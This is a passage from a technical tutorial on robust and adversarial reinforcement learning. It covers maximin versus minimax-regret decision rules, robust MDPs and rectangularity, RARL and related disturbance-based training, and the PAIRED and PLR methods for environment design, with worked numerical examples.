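If we add a level D whose goal is walled off, all three policies have a lowest return of 0, and maximin return can no longer distinguish them. Such a level is useless as a test, but a return-minimising adversary can pick one every time. The example mazes that Dennis and colleagues show for this kind of adversary have unreachable goals.

The regret on level D is 0 for every policy, because the best achievable return is also 0. A regret-seeking opponent can expect 87/46 from the other levels, so it has no reason to choose D. Even with a penalty of 1 per step and episodes of 100 steps, every policy earns −100 in the sealed maze, so the regret is still 0. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the opponent also avoids levels that are too easy, since the policy already does about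 as well as possible there. The opponent is left with levels that some policy can solve but the current one can't.

This advantage depends on levels having different best returns. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that maximin return and minimax regret are equivalent when the best achievable outcome is the same in all circumstances. For example, if every maze has a reachable goal and the best return is always 1, regret is 1 minus the return, and both opponents choose the same levels. A designer who can remove unsolvable levels and put the rest on a common scale may not need regret.

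Milnor's axioms do not require a cautious designer to keep hopeless levels in the comparison either. Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that his derivation of maximin return assumes overlapping ranges of payoffs. For levels, this means that the best possible return on each level must be higher than the worst possible return on every other. An unsolvable maze breaks this condition because its best return is no higher than the return for failing on any other level. The axioms then also allow a rule that ignores the hopeless level and applies maximin return to the rest.

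Regret is much harder to calculate than return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, because it requires the optimal policy for each level. Training methods therefore estimate it. For example, the PAIRED algorithm of Dennis and colleagues uses the score of a second learner.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

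In many tasks the designer mainly wants the policy to succeed wherever success is possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret selects such a policy under these conditions:

1. Every achievable return counts either as a success, between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or as a failure, between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$. Every success is worth more than every failure, so $F_{max} < S_{min}$.
2. Successes differ from each other by less than the gap between the two classes: $S_{max} - S_{min} < S_{min} - F_{max}$.
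3. Failures also differ by less than the gap: $F_{max} - F_{min} < S_{min} - F_{max}$.
4. Some single policy succeeds on every level where any policy can.

The proof uses the policy from condition 4. On a solvable level, both this policy and the best policy succeed, so by condition 2 its regret is smaller than the gap. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so by condition 3 its regret is again smaller than the gap. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

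Breaking condition 2 or 3 can make minimax regret select the wrong policy. In these examples, any positive return is a success:

| Broken condition | Returns of the policy that succeeds wherever possible | Returns of its rival | Largest regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: successes differ too much | 10 and 10 | 100 and 0 | 90 and 10 |
| 3: failures differ too much | 10 and −100 | 0 and 0 | 100 and 10 |

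In the first row, the rule allows a failure on the second level in exchange for a much bigger success on the first. In the second row, nobody can solve the second level, and the rule trades a success on the first level for a less severe failure on the second.

The two-armed maze breaks condition 4, because whichever arm the learner searches, it fails in a maze that some other policy would have solved.

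Condition 1 also has to cover the expected returns of random policies. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, a generalist earns 75 on each of five levels. Five specialists each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, which differs for each specialist. A return of at least 75 is a success. If the learner must pick one policy, minimax regret selects the generalist, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each specialist. But an even mixture of the specialists has an expected return of 80 and an expected regret of 20 on every level. So if mixing is allowed, minimax regret selects the mixture, even though it fails one time in five and the generalist never fails.

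The chance of failure on any solvable level is still at most one in three, because each failure incurs regret of at least the gap, which is 75 here, and the generalist achieves an expected regret of 25. If every success is worth exactly 1 and every failure exactly 0, the chance of failure is zero by the same argument. These limits matter because equilibrium strategies are often mixed.

The reward in the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Reaching the goal at step $M$ of a possible $T$ earned $1 - 0.9M/T$, and failing earned 0. Successes were worth anything from 0.1 to almost 1, a range of about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the slowest success was only 0.1. Their policies may still have learned to solve mazes, but the theorem can't explain why. When failure earns 0, a designer who wants the guarantee should make the slowest success worth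 more than half as much as the fastest, for example with a reward of $1 - 0.4M/T$.

Neither of the other rules offers the same guarantee. Equal weights selects one of the five specialists over the generalist, because a specialist's mean return is 80 and the generalist's is 75. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the specialists' mean returns average 80 under any fixed distribution of levels, so at least one of them beats the generalist. With maximin return, a single unsolvable level can lead to the selection of a policy that never succeeds. If one policy earns 100 on a solvable level and −1 on an unsolvable one, while another earns 0 on both, the rule selects the second because its worst return is higher.

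### The price of each rule

With equal weights, levels that are rare in the training distribution have little effect on the policy's average reward. If one random layout in a million is a proper labyrinth, failing in every labyrinth lowers that average by at most a millionth of the reward for a success, even if the policy will later have to work in one.

Choosing by maximin return can mean giving up almost any gain to avoid a tiny loss. Luce and Raiffa compare an option that returns 0 or 100, depending on the circumstances, with one that always returns 1. Maximin selects the second, and would still do so if the 1 were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Maximin can also make evidence useless. *Econometrics For Decision Making* considers a planner who must choose a medical treatment using the results of a randomised trial, and notes that the maximin choice is the same whatever the results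 are.

Minimax regret takes no account of how often a level occurs. Suppose level B turns up once in a thousand episodes and levels A and C share the rest equally. P1 then earns about 6 on average and P3 about 3.5. Minimax regret still selects P3, because P1 has a regret of 4 on a level that the learner will almost never see. Beukman and colleagues add that several policies can tie for the smallest maximum regret and still differ a lot on common levels, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one of them. (Regret that no policy can remove causes further trouble in training.)

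The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, also doubted that a difference in payoffs measures regret. He asked whether dropping from 5 to 3 is equivalent to dropping from 11 to 9. In reinforcement learning, this doubt applies to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the returns on level C by 10 raises P3's largest regret to 30 and P1's to 10, and minimax regret then selects P2. A designer who uses minimax regret has to make sure that a point of reward is worth the same on every level.

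All three rules assume complete ignorance, but designers usually know something about where a policy will be used. Hurwicz proposed ruling out the probability distributions that seem implausible and applying a cautious rule to the rest. Suppose the designer is confident that level B makes up at most 5% of cases. The largest expected regret over the remaining distributions is then 1.15 for P1, 7 for P2 and 3 for P3, so the cautious choice changes from P3 to P1. Luce and Raiffa liked the idea but thought it too vague as a general solution, since someone still has to decide which distributions are plausible.

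## How does a learner prepare for an opponent that controls the physics?

Hurwicz's compromise, in which a designer rules out what seems implausible and is cautious about the rest, works for physics as well as for levels. A designer rarely knows an environment's transition probabilities exactly, because they usually come from past data or from a simulator that leaves things out. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices*, warned that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

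A **robust Markov decision process** replaces the single estimate of the transition probabilities with an **uncertainty set**, which contains all the transition probabilities the environment player may choose. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst choice in the set. This is also maximin return, but the environment player chooses the physics instead of the level.

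Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 7, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 8 on average, so an ordinary planner takes it. If the opponent can lower the probability to 0.6, the gamble is worth only 6 in the worst case, so a robust planner takes the sure 7.

The figure of 0.6 could come from data. If the gamble has paid out 12 times in 15 trials, a rough 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 0.6 to 1. After 52 wins in 65 trials, the interval starts just above 0.7, so the worst case is just above 7 and the robust planner gambles after all. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build uncertainty sets in a similar way. They use a record of past behaviour to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then find the policy with the best worst-case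 performance over that region. The policy's real return can fall below that worst case only if the region doesn't contain the true parameters.

### Planning one step at a time

Planning in an ordinary Markov decision process works backwards. The planner first finds the value of the last states, meaning the best expected return from there on, then uses these values to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the same method works against an opponent, under a condition explained below. In the version with discounting, the **robust Bellman equation** is

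$$V(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The ordinary equation is the same except that it has one known $p$ and no minimum.

To apply the equation, suppose the agent must cross a bridge to reach the earlier choice. It crosses successfully with probability 0.9, which the opponent may lower to 0.8, and gets nothing if it falls. It can instead stay where it is and collect 6. With no discounting, the ordinary planner values the far side at 8, so crossing is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the agent should cross. The robust planner values the far side at 7, so crossing is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and the agent should stay.

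Iyengar's proof depends on splitting one large minimisation into many small ones. A policy's worst-case return is the minimum over all the opponent's allowed plans, where a plan fixes the probabilities at every step. If the choice at one step never restricts the choices at later steps, the opponent can minimise the future return separately for each possible next state, then use those results to choose the present probabilities. This independence is called **rectangularity** because the allowed plans form a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

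Under this condition, much of the ordinary theory still holds. Iyengar shows that the agent needs neither memory nor randomness, and that the usual methods of repeatedly improving values or policies still work. The extra computation is typically a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion for sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its robust algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

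These results concern planning with a table of states and a given uncertainty set. They don't establish how much experience a designer needs to build a set small enough to be useful. In the gambling example, building one took about 65 trials for a single probability.

### The price of separate choices

In Iyengar's version, the opponent makes a separate choice for each action as well as for each state. In the two-armed maze, such an opponent could leave whichever arm the agent searches empty, so the agent would always get 0, even if it picked an arm at random.

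Under a weaker condition, **s-rectangularity**, the opponent still chooses separately at each state but must fix the consequences of all the actions there together. It then has to put the goal in one arm before the agent picks, so a randomising policy can earn 2/3 again. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives a unified method for solving a broad class of s-rectangular problems.

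Both versions are too cautious when the same unknown affects the whole task. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by sliding down a ramp and then climbing a slope. Friction is the same on both, either low or high. Low friction helps with the slide but hinders the climb. The table gives the chances of success.

| Friction | Slide | Climb | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low everywhere | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
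| High everywhere | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Opponent chooses separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The route succeeds 45% of the time at any friction level. A rectangular opponent can combine high friction on the ramp with low friction on the slope, lowering the success rate to 25%. Given a detour that succeeds 40% of the time, the robust planner takes it, even though the original route has a better chance in every world that could exist. If low friction were the worst case on both the ramp and the slope, the opponent would choose it for both, and rectangularity would not lower the estimate.

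Letting the opponent make separate choices also makes the planner pessimistic about statistical errors. For example, ten different gambles might each pay 10 for a win and have won 12 of 15 independent trials. A rectangular opponent lowers all ten probabilities of winning to 0.6, which makes the gambles worth 60 in total, so the robust planner prefers ten sure payments of 7. But all ten estimates are very unlikely to be this much too high. A rough 95% interval for the gambles' combined value starts at about 74, which is more than the 70 from the sure payments.

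Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity is not always appropriate. He finds it particularly troublesome for tasks with no fixed end, because the agent can return to the same state many times and a rectangular opponent may change the physics between visits. He adds that the effects are not serious if the agent is limited to policies that stay the same over time.

Dropping the condition altogether makes planning much harder. One choice by the opponent can then affect many states at once, so the planner has to consider all those effects together and can no longer solve the problem state by state. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that finding the best robust policy for a general uncertainty set is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Even finding the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard.

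*Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2022) proposes a compromise in which the transition probabilities are linear functions of a common set of uncertain factors. States that depend on the same factor then change together, as the ramp and the slope should. The designer has to know which factors matter, but that is often easier to judge than thousands of separate probabilities.

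### An opponent built from a batch of data

Sometimes the learner can't experiment and has only a fixed batch of recorded steps, each containing a state $x$, an action, the reward $r$ and the next state $y$. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues let the opponent choose any environment consistent with the batch.

If only the data constrained the opponent, it could choose any rewards and transitions between the recorded points, so Fonteneau and colleagues also limit how sharply these can change from one state to another. The environment is deterministic. If two states are a distance $d$ apart, taking the same action in both gives rewards that differ by at most $L_\rho d$ and next states that are at most $L_f d$ apart. The designer must supply these two constants. The learner chooses all $T$ actions in advance, and the opponent then picks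 the worst environment for that sequence that fits the data and the limits.

Finding that environment exactly is difficult, so they calculate a lower bound on the return instead. The method strings together recorded steps that use the planned actions. These steps don't quite join up, because one may end at $y_{t-1}$ while the next begins at a slightly different state $x_t$. Each jump incurs a penalty:

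$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r_t - L_{T-t}\,\lVert y_{t-1}-x_t\rVert\big], \qquad L_N = L_\rho\,(1+L_f+\dots+L_f^{N-1})$$

The starting state takes the place of $y_{-1}$. The factor $L_{T-t}$ bounds how much a jump could change the rewards from that point on, so early jumps usually carry more weight.

For example, suppose three recorded steps each have a reward of 5, with $L_\rho = 2$ and $L_f = 1$. The first step begins at the starting state, the second begins 0.5 away from where the first ended, and the third begins 0.25 away from where the second ended. The penalties are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the three actions earn at least 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 in any environment the opponent may choose.

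The algorithm, which Fonteneau and colleagues call CGRL (Cautious Generalization Reinforcement Learning), finds the string of records with the highest bound. This is a shortest-path problem, and the computation grows with the square of the number of records. If the data are dense enough, the resulting actions are optimal.

Fonteneau and colleagues tested CGRL in a simulated environment where a robot has to reach a rewarding area beyond a puddle that carries heavy penalties. With records from the whole environment, CGRL and a standard method, fitted Q iteration, both led the robot around the puddle. The researchers then deleted the records with the heavy penalties. Fitted Q iteration estimated the missing values from nearby states and sent the robot straight through the puddle. CGRL still led the robot around it, because the opponent could put something bad wherever data was missing.

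The demonstration is clear, but the guarantee weakens quickly over long tasks. If $L_f = 2$ and $L_\rho = 2$, the penalty factor for a jump with 20 steps to go is more than two million. The bound is then almost uninformative unless the recorded steps join up almost exactly. The limits on abrupt change also fail at a wall or a cliff edge, where a tiny difference in position can have a large effect.

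### Errors in the model as forces

A walking robot's joint angles are continuous, so its states can't all be listed in a table. An alternative is to train the opponent by reinforcement learning as well. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows how to treat the physics as the opponent's policy. The opponent's state is the agent's current state and action, its action is the agent's next state, and its policy is the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Standard methods for improving policies can therefore adjust the physics too. But an opponent with complete freedom could move the agent away from the goal every time, so a method for robustness has to restrict it.

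In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) allow the opponent only to apply forces. They argue that an error in the model and an outside force can have the same effect. If a simulated cart has a mass of 1 and the real one has a mass of 1.25, a force of 10 gives the simulated cart an acceleration of 10 and the real cart an acceleration of 8. Adding a disturbance force of −2 in the simulator also reduces the simulated cart's acceleration to 8, so a policy that handles such disturbances should also handle the heavier cart.

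The disturbance that imitates the extra mass opposes the policy's force and is always a fifth as large, so a force of 20 requires a disturbance of −4. An adversary limited to a force of 2 can therefore imitate the heavier cart only while the policy uses forces up to 10. The adversary can also push in ways that no change of mass would produce, which may make the policy more cautious than necessary.

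The idea comes from **H-infinity control**, a branch of control theory that treats nature as an opponent in a zero-sum game. It measures a controller by the worst ratio of output energy to disturbance energy:

$$\lVert T_\pi \rVert_\infty^2 = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_k \lVert y_k \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2}$$

Here $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$, and $y_k$ is the quantity the controller should keep small, such as a robot's distance from its intended path. Suppose half of the robot's error carries over to the next step and any new push adds to it. A steady push of 1 drives the error towards 2, so the squared error approaches four times the squared push. No other pattern of pushes gives a higher ratio, so the measure equals 4. If the robot corrects itself more strongly, so that only a fifth of the error carries over, the measure falls to about 1.6.

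Solving such games exactly is feasible only for small systems. Pinto and colleagues therefore train two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the adversary, which chooses the size and direction of the pushes. Their method, known as RARL, works as follows:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run episodes in which both players act at every time step. Update the policy several times to raise its return.
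3. Hold the policy fixed and run more episodes. Update the adversary several times to lower the policy's return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes, as the board-game defenders did to their fixed attacker. Whether training the policy and adversary in turns reaches an equilibrium is uncertain even for simple linear systems. The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. With a maximum force of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and with larger forces the policy trains more on its worst episodes.

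### What the pushes achieved

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving a two-legged "cheetah", a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a walker. The adversary pushed on the pole, the swimmer's centre, the feet of the hopper and the walker, and the torso and feet of the cheetah. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starting points with the adversary, and another 50 with a baseline that used the same learning algorithm without one.

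The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbed it.

| | Pole | Cheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1000 | 5093 | 358 | 3614 | 5418 |
| RARL | 1000 | 5444 | 354 | 3590 | 5854 |

The best RARL policy clearly beat the baseline on two tasks, by 7% for the cheetah and 8% for the walker. It tied on the pole task and was slightly behind on the other two. The results across all 50 policies favour RARL more strongly, with a higher mean reward on all four of the harder tasks and much less variation between runs on the hopper. This is useful because many training runs on such tasks never produce a stable gait.

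In the main test, Pinto and colleagues trained each policy with standard masses and friction, then altered them. When the friction changed, the baseline's rewards fell sharply and RARL's fell less. RARL also earned significantly more than the baseline in most combinations of altered mass and friction for the hopper and the cheetah. It did better against a newly trained adversary too, although this is less surprising because it had trained against similar ones.

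However, the baseline had trained without any variation at all. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a hostile opponent works better than random pushes or random masses. (Dennis and colleagues later used the hopper to compare a return-minimising adversary with a regret-seeking one.)

In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) made a more demanding comparison on real machines. The task was to swing up and balance a pendulum mounted on either a cart or a rotating arm. Their opponent could disturb the state, action and observation, and could change the physical parameters by up to 15%. Because they knew the approximate equations of motion, they could calculate the worst disturbance directly, without training a second network. This disturbance moves the system in the direction that lowers the value function fastest, as far as the limits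 allow.

The policies were trained in simulation and then tested on real pendulums, with and without small weights attached. The robust policy controlled the pendulums better than the other policies did, including those trained with domain randomisation, and the weights hardly changed its performance. But it had done worse in the unmodified simulator, particularly with the rotating arm, where its average reward for the pendulum's position was −37.0, compared with −22.3 for the same method without an opponent.

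The robust policy also had an unexpected weakness. It reacted to small errors with almost full force, which helped overcome friction in the cart's drive. On the rotating arm, however, small delays in the control loop made it switch rapidly between strong actions and shake the pendulum while balancing it. About 90% of its penalty for using the motor came from this phase, compared with 10% for the policy trained without an opponent. The uncertainty set didn't include delays, and the strong reactions that protected the policy against the errors in the set made it more sensitive to delays.

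### Opponents that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that an adversary with enough force can make any task impossible, and that very large forces make learning unstable even before that point. When the task is impossible, the policy gets a poor return whatever it does, so it learns very little. Lutter and colleagues ran into this problem with a version of their method that learned only from states the current policy visited. The opponent kept the policy from balancing the pendulum, so the policy never discovered the reward for doing so. The same limits on the opponent had caused no such failure when training covered the whole range of states, and tighter limits fixed the problem.

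Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, saw three kinds of failure when they trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes. Some policies became too cautious, and others never recovered from early failures. In other cases, the adversary always applied the largest disturbance it could, and the policy overfitted to this behaviour.

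Ma and colleagues' remedy is to make the game only partly competitive. At each time step, the adversary earns one bonus for keeping its disturbance of the car's acceleration below the limit and another for doing the same with the steering. Early in training, even a small disturbance can upset the car, so the adversary does best to push gently and collect the bonuses. As the policy improves, gentle pushes no longer upset the car, and stronger ones become worthwhile. The researchers also tried training each player against the other's average past behaviour, a method called neural fictitious self-play.

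The two changes worked best together. The resulting policy had no collisions under extreme random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. Ma and colleagues then changed the car itself, first by limiting how fast the steering could turn, to match a real test vehicle, and then by varying the distances to the axles. The combined method reduced collisions but slightly worsened driving performance. Most of the other adversarial methods, including RARL, were less safe and less efficient than ordinary training in these tests, which shows that training against an adversary can make a policy less robust.

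Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, measured the trade-off more directly. Their adversary changes the policy's actions instead of pushing the robot. If the policy chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar{a}$, the robot carries out $(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon\bar{a}$. A strong adversary with $\epsilon = 0.2$ badly reduced the hopper's and the cheetah's rewards in the training environment, while a weak one with $\epsilon = 0.01$ did little harm. But when the masses changed, training against the strong adversary usually protected the policy better.

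No single value of $\epsilon$ was best for every robot, so Liu and colleagues adjust it during training based on how the distance between the two players' actions compares with its recent average. They tested four simulated robots, each under 121 combinations of mass and friction. The adaptive method outperformed both a fixed $\epsilon$ and training without an adversary on all four, most clearly on the hopper and the walker. It also outperformed choosing $\epsilon$ at random, so the gain did not come from varying $\epsilon$ alone.

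Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, return to the ratio in H-infinity control. Their adversary maximises the policy's total cost divided by the total squared disturbance:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $c_{k+1}$ is the cost after step $k$, such as the squared angle of a tilting pole. Doubling every push multiplies the denominator by four, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose a push of 1 causes a cost of 2 and a push of 2 causes a cost of 6. A zero-sum adversary would choose the bigger push because it causes the higher cost. In the ratio game, the adversary would choose the smaller push, because it scores 2 and the bigger one scores 1.5.

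Lee and Lee trained 20 policies with each method on two balancing tasks. In the harder task, a cart balances two poles joined end to end, and the episode ends with a penalty if they fall. Under a constant sideways force of 4, the ratio method had an average cost of 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, its closest rival. The poles fell in 8% of the ratio method's episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the main rival methods. At a force of 6, more than the adversary could use in training, the ratio method's advantage almost disappeared and the poles fell in 78% of its episodes.

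On the easier single-pole task, the ratio method was not the best on any measure. The table gives average costs, so lower is better. The last column is for the worst combination of pole and cart masses.

| Training | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
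| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Ratio method | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The policies vary a lot between runs, and Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference here between the ratio method and the best other method in each column. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that practice against forces prepares a policy for a different mass. RARL did about as well as training without any variation, while random masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed. The two-pole task gave the idea more support. The ratio method had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations, although it did badly when the lower pole was light and the upper one heavy. Random forces were the best of the other methods in most conditions on this task, so part of the benefit of an adversary may come simply from practice with disturbances.

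Although the ratio method comes from H-infinity control, it has no H-infinity guarantee, because Lee and Lee's ratio covers only the disturbances that their trained adversary produces. The H-infinity measure covers the worst possible disturbance.

### Randomness in place of an opponent

A learner can gain some robustness without training against an adversary. **Entropy-maximising reinforcement learning** rewards a policy for both its return and the randomness of its actions. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, measures this randomness. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine proved that this training solves some robust reinforcement learning problems.

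The connection is easiest to see for a single decision with $n$ possible actions. Suppose an opponent knows the policy and can lower the reward for each action $a$ by an amount $d(a)$. A negative amount raises the reward. The opponent has a budget, which is that the average of $e^{d(a)}$ over the actions may not exceed 1. It can therefore make one action worse only by making others better. The policy's worst-case return is then

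$$\min_{d} \sum_a \pi(a)\,[r(a) - d(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) + H(\pi) - \log n$$

The opponent achieves this minimum with $d(a) = \log(n\pi(a))$, which penalises the actions the policy takes most often. Since $\log n$ is a constant, the policy with the highest return plus entropy also has the best worst-case return.

For example, suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0. A policy that always takes the first action is guaranteed only 0.31, because the opponent can concentrate on lowering that action's reward. The entropy-maximising policy takes the first action 73% of the time and the second 27%. The opponent's best reply makes both actions worth 0.62, so the policy is guaranteed that much. If the opponent leaves the rewards alone, this policy earns 0.73 on average, whereas always taking the first action earns 1.

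This protection adds little computation because it needs no second network or alternating training. A larger weight on entropy corresponds to a stronger opponent, but the designer has little control over what the protection covers and cannot set a budget specifically for friction or payload mass. Lutter and colleagues found that entropy-maximising training helped their comparison policies on the real pendulums, as did starting the training episodes from a wider range of positions. Liu and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which also maximises entropy, as their baseline, and adding their adaptive adversary still improved its results when mass and friction changed.

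## How does a regret-seeking designer build training environments?

A regret-seeking adversary has no incentive to propose impossible levels, but regret can rarely be computed exactly. Methods for unsupervised environment design (UED) therefore need a way to estimate regret and a way to obtain levels where it is high.

### Two learners and a builder

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), an algorithm by Dennis and colleagues, trains three neural networks. The **protagonist** is the policy that training is meant to produce. The **antagonist** is a second learner, whose return is used as an estimate of the best achievable return. The **adversary** is trained to build levels where the antagonist earns a higher return than the protagonist.

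In the maze experiments, the adversary works on a grid with 169 free squares. It places the agent, then the goal, and then makes 50 attempts to add a wall block, seeing the unfinished maze before each one. It also receives random numbers as input, which let it vary its mazes. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
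3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward. The protagonist receives the same number with a minus sign.
5. PPO updates all three networks.

If $G^A_i$ and $G^P_i$ are the two learners' returns in episode $i$ of $n$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \max_i G^A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G^P_i$$

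The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can lower the regret only by raising its own return. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving both learners the ordinary maze reward. This produced policies that solved longer mazes, perhaps because regret is a noisy signal that depends on the other learner's luck. But they used regret to train the policies in their transfer tests.

Taking the antagonist's best episode reduces noise, since a single success proves that the level is solvable. It also makes the regret estimate positive when neither learner is better than the other. Suppose both have the same policy, which solves a maze half the time, with a return of 0.8 for each success and 0 for each failure. The antagonist's best return will usually be 0.8 and the protagonist's mean about 0.4, so the adversary's reward is about 0.4. This rewards the adversary for building mazes that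 the learners solve only sometimes.

Under PAIRED's equilibrium theorem, the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy if the adversary and the antagonist act as a team. Dennis and colleagues tried two variants that break up this team. In one, whichever learner was doing better served as the antagonist, and in the other, a population of learners took turns. Both transferred less well than the original.

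### A round with numbers

With the maze reward of $1 - 0.9M/T$ for reaching the goal at step $M$, and episodes of up to $T = 250$ steps, four mazes might give these results:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's mean return | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.91 (goal at step 25) | 0.82 (goal at step 50) | 0.09 |
| Easy but new | 0.82 (goal at step 50) | 0 (always fails) | 0.82 |
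| Hard | 0.28 (goal at step 200) | 0 (always fails) | 0.28 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes it quickly and gets a large bonus for speed. Once the protagonist can reach the goal of that maze at step 60, the adversary's reward for it falls to about 0.04, and the hard maze now gives the highest reward. The training mazes should therefore get harder as the protagonist improves, without any schedule from the designer.

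If every success were worth 1, the easy and the hard maze would give the designer the same reward. Some pressure towards easier mazes would remain, because the antagonist is also learning and a maze it can't yet solve gives the designer no reward.

The adversary needs some solvable mazes to start learning. Dennis and colleagues tested an adversary that went through the grid square by square, choosing what to put in each. The solved mazes had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version described above. They suspect that a random adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both learners then fail, so the regret is zero and the adversary gets no signal about what to change.

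### PAIRED in mazes and on the hopper

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a worst-case adversary, which was the same level builder without an antagonist. Only PAIRED kept producing solvable mazes with longer and longer paths. They then tested the policies, which see only a five-by-five patch of the maze, on layouts absent from training. All three methods transferred well to mazes with a different number of scattered blocks, although the worst-case adversary did worse than the other two with 50 blocks.

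The harder tests included Labyrinth, which is a spiral, and Maze, whose branching corridors force the agent to back out of dead ends. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |
| Worst-case adversary | 10 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0 | 0 |

These are small samples. The 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts, and the attempts come from only five trained policies.

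The second experiment used the simulated hopper. The adversary applied forces to its joints, and the limit on those forces rose over 300 rounds from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the policy's reward to zero, where it remained for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but kept the task feasible, and the resulting policy performed better with altered mass and friction. The experiment deliberately used a worst-case adversary without carefully chosen limits, so it shows that using regret can save a designer the work of tuning those limits, but not that regret beats a worst-case adversary with good ones.

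### Choosing among random levels

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build mazes by trial and error while the protagonist it is trying to challenge keeps changing. **Prioritised level replay** (PLR) avoids this problem by having a random generator build the levels and only choosing which ones to repeat. It is selective because many randomly sampled levels contribute little to learning, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) explains. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) tested the method on the 16 Procgen games.

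PLR keeps a memory of several thousand levels, each with a score for how much the policy could still learn there. Before each episode, PLR randomly either draws a new level from the generator or replays one from memory. It trains the policy on the level, updates the score, and keeps the level if it scores higher than the one in memory least likely to be replayed. The original score was the average size of the policy's errors in predicting its own return. Later versions use estimates of regret.

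Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the choice of a level to replay also depends on how long ago it last came up. For level $i$, the replay probability is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

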